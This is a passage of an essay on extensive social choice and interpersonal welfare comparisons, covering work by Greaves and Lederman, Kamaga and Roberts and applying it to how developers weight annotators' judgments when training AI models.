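One could prevent the circle by requiring everyone to accept Neil's preferences when they imagine being Neil. But Olga may think so little of a banker's values that she would rather be an academic even if she had Neil's tastes. Greaves and Lederman don't consider this irrational, unless rational preferences must also match the facts about well-being.

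If people can still disagree under that extra requirement about whether Olga's life is better than Neil's, any such disagreement makes their lives incomparable. If they can't, the account is circular, because preferences are rational when they match well-being, and well-being is whatever rational preferences favour. Greaves and Lederman therefore advise defenders of the preference theory to use something else, such as positions in people's own rankings or basic facts about how strongly people want things.

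Kamaga (2006), in *Extensive social choice and the problem of paternalism*, asks how a planner should handle these conflicts. Each person assigns a utility to everybody, so a society of n people has n² utilities for each outcome. In one example, a person rates their own welfare at 4 in the first outcome and 2 in the second, while somebody else rates that person's welfare at 3 and 5. All the other utilities are the same in both outcomes.

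Kamaga shows that if outcomes are treated as equally good whenever two opinions conflict like this, however large the differences, then every outcome is as good as every other. Suppose x is better than y for Ann in her own opinion, and nobody else sees any difference. Take a third outcome that Ann considers worse for her than both, but Ben considers better for her than both. The third outcome ties with x and with y, so x and y must tie as well, although nobody prefers y.

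Kamaga's alternatives include adding up only people's ratings of themselves and adding up all ratings with extra weight on self-ratings. With a weight of 2 on self-ratings and 1 on the others, the first outcome in the example wins by 4 to 2. Both methods assume that different people's ratings share a unit.

The order in which a planner combines the ratings can also matter. Suppose Dora gives Ann 10 and Ben 0 in state x, while Emil gives Ann 0 and Ben 10. In state y, both observers give both people 4. A planner who averages across observers first gets 5 for each person in x and 4 in y, and so prefers x. A planner who first finds the lowest utility in each observer's ratings gets 0 from both observers in x and 4 in y, and so prefers y. Dora and Emil agree that x is very unequal, but their ratings average to equal utilities because they disagree about who is worse off.

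### Who decides in AI training

Annotators are often in Dora's position, since they judge responses meant for other people. The developer then decides how much each annotator's judgment counts, sometimes without deliberately choosing. If Ann labels 300 comparisons and Ben labels 100, ordinary pooled training gives Ann's judgments three times the total weight. Weighting each of Ben's comparisons by three would make their total weights equal. With ratings, the developer also chooses how to rescale each person's numbers, which determines how much a point from one person counts relative to a point from another.

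A written standard can replace the annotators' comparisons. Suppose the instructions put accuracy above a friendly tone, and the developer discards labels that don't follow them. On that question, whoever wrote the instructions is like the dictator in Roberts' theorem, because their view prevails whatever the annotators think. This may be sensible if the annotators can't judge what is at stake, and if the standard is published, outsiders can at least criticise it.

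Surveys can inform such a standard. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that 49% of respondents asked for truthfulness, 22% for politeness and 22% for utility, while 18% objected to models that influence users' opinions or are biased. A developer could reasonably put truthfulness first on this evidence. But the percentages show only how many people mentioned each value, not how much politeness anyone would give up for a more truthful answer, or how to weigh one person's sacrifice against another's.

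In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (2020), Gates, Griffiths and Dragan asked participants to choose drinks for groups whose members had different utilities. The choices best fitted maximin but were also consistent with maximising total utility. The task supplied the utilities, so it tested how people combine them after someone has compared them.

Small groups may be able to settle the comparisons among themselves. *MAP* (2025) describes a system of language-model agents that helps several users manage conflicting preferences and schedules. Participants in its user study found it draining to resolve such conflicts by hand. One said that the system should follow the rules because they reflected what "we, as a group, want and value". The study didn't test which trade-offs users would accept, and negotiating is far easier for people who share a schedule than for millions of strangers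 using the same chatbot.

### Appointing an observer

Some societies might respond to Roberts' theorem by choosing an observer through a fair procedure. The observer would be a "dictator" only in the sense that their comparisons prevail in every case. An elected official could have that role, or a citizens' panel that publishes its reasons. People who disagree with the official's comparisons may still accept the official's right to make them.

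This is a good reply to the complaint that relying on one observer is always illegitimate, but it doesn't show that the observer's comparisons are correct. A developer who relies on it should therefore describe the resulting score as the judgment of an authorised body, not as a measurement of total welfare. The procedure also has to choose the observer without using the disputed comparisons. If it picks whichever observer agrees most with the others, it is itself a rule for merging comparisons. Since no single observer always prevails under that rule, it must violate one of Roberts' conditions.

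### Compromise with a zero point

A meaningful zero for utility would allow a real compromise between observers' comparisons. Roberts gives the example of a population norm, the utility level above which adding a person is desirable. Setting the norm at zero turns each observer's comparisons into a ratio scale.

The zeros are less controversial in an example from biology. Bossert, Qi and Weymark (2012), in *Extensive Social Choice and the Measurement of Group Fitness in Biological Hierarchies*, treat survival and reproduction as two "evaluators" of the cells in an organism. One existing index totals the cells' scores for survival and for reproduction separately, then multiplies the two totals. If one cell scores 1 for survival and 0 for reproduction, and another scores 0 for survival and 1 for reproduction, the index is 1, although neither cell could both survive and reproduce alone. Zero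 has a clear meaning for both scores, and changing the unit of either one doesn't alter how the index ranks organisms.

Welfare is harder, because Dora and Emil may disagree about where zero lies. The square-root rule works only with positive numbers, so it can't be used if Dora thinks Ben's life is below zero and Emil thinks it is above. Even if they agree on zero, somebody has to choose the powers to which Dora's and Emil's numbers are raised. In the original example, equal powers make Ann's gain and Ben's loss tie, but a power of ⅔ for Dora and ⅓ for Emil makes Ann's gain 1.59 and Ben's loss 1.26.

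A developer might treat receiving no reply as zero. Annotators could probably agree on what that means, but the resulting scale would measure how much a response benefits its reader, not how well off the reader is.

### Acting where observers agree

The planner can also leave some options unranked, which Ooghe and Lauwers list among the ways to avoid a dictator. Dora and Emil's disagreement then sets a range of weights, as in Sen's partial comparability. Dora counts a unit of Ben's utility as half a unit of Ann's, and Emil counts it as two. Both would accept the earlier policy that raises Ann's utility by 5 units and lowers Ben's by 2, so the planner can adopt it without deciding who is right. Pivato finds that even very weak assumptions about comparability can narrow the options to a relatively small set.

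But agreement becomes rarer as observers are added. If a third observer counts Ben's unit as worth three of Ann's, the policy lowers the total by 1 by that observer's count, and the planner can no longer rank it. With thousands of annotators, one annotator with an extreme view could block almost any comparison, much as in Greaves and Lederman's theorem.

A planner could disregard small minorities. Roberts suggests assigning probabilities to the possible utility functions and ranking two states only when most of the probability favours one. If a developer considers 100 observers equally credible, this might mean ranking one response above another only when at least 90 observers agree. The threshold prevents a single observer from blocking a decision, but it can make the rankings intransitive. Ninety observers might prefer response A to B, and ninety might prefer B to C, while only eighty prefer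 A to C. The developer would then rank A above B and B above C, but leave A and C unranked.
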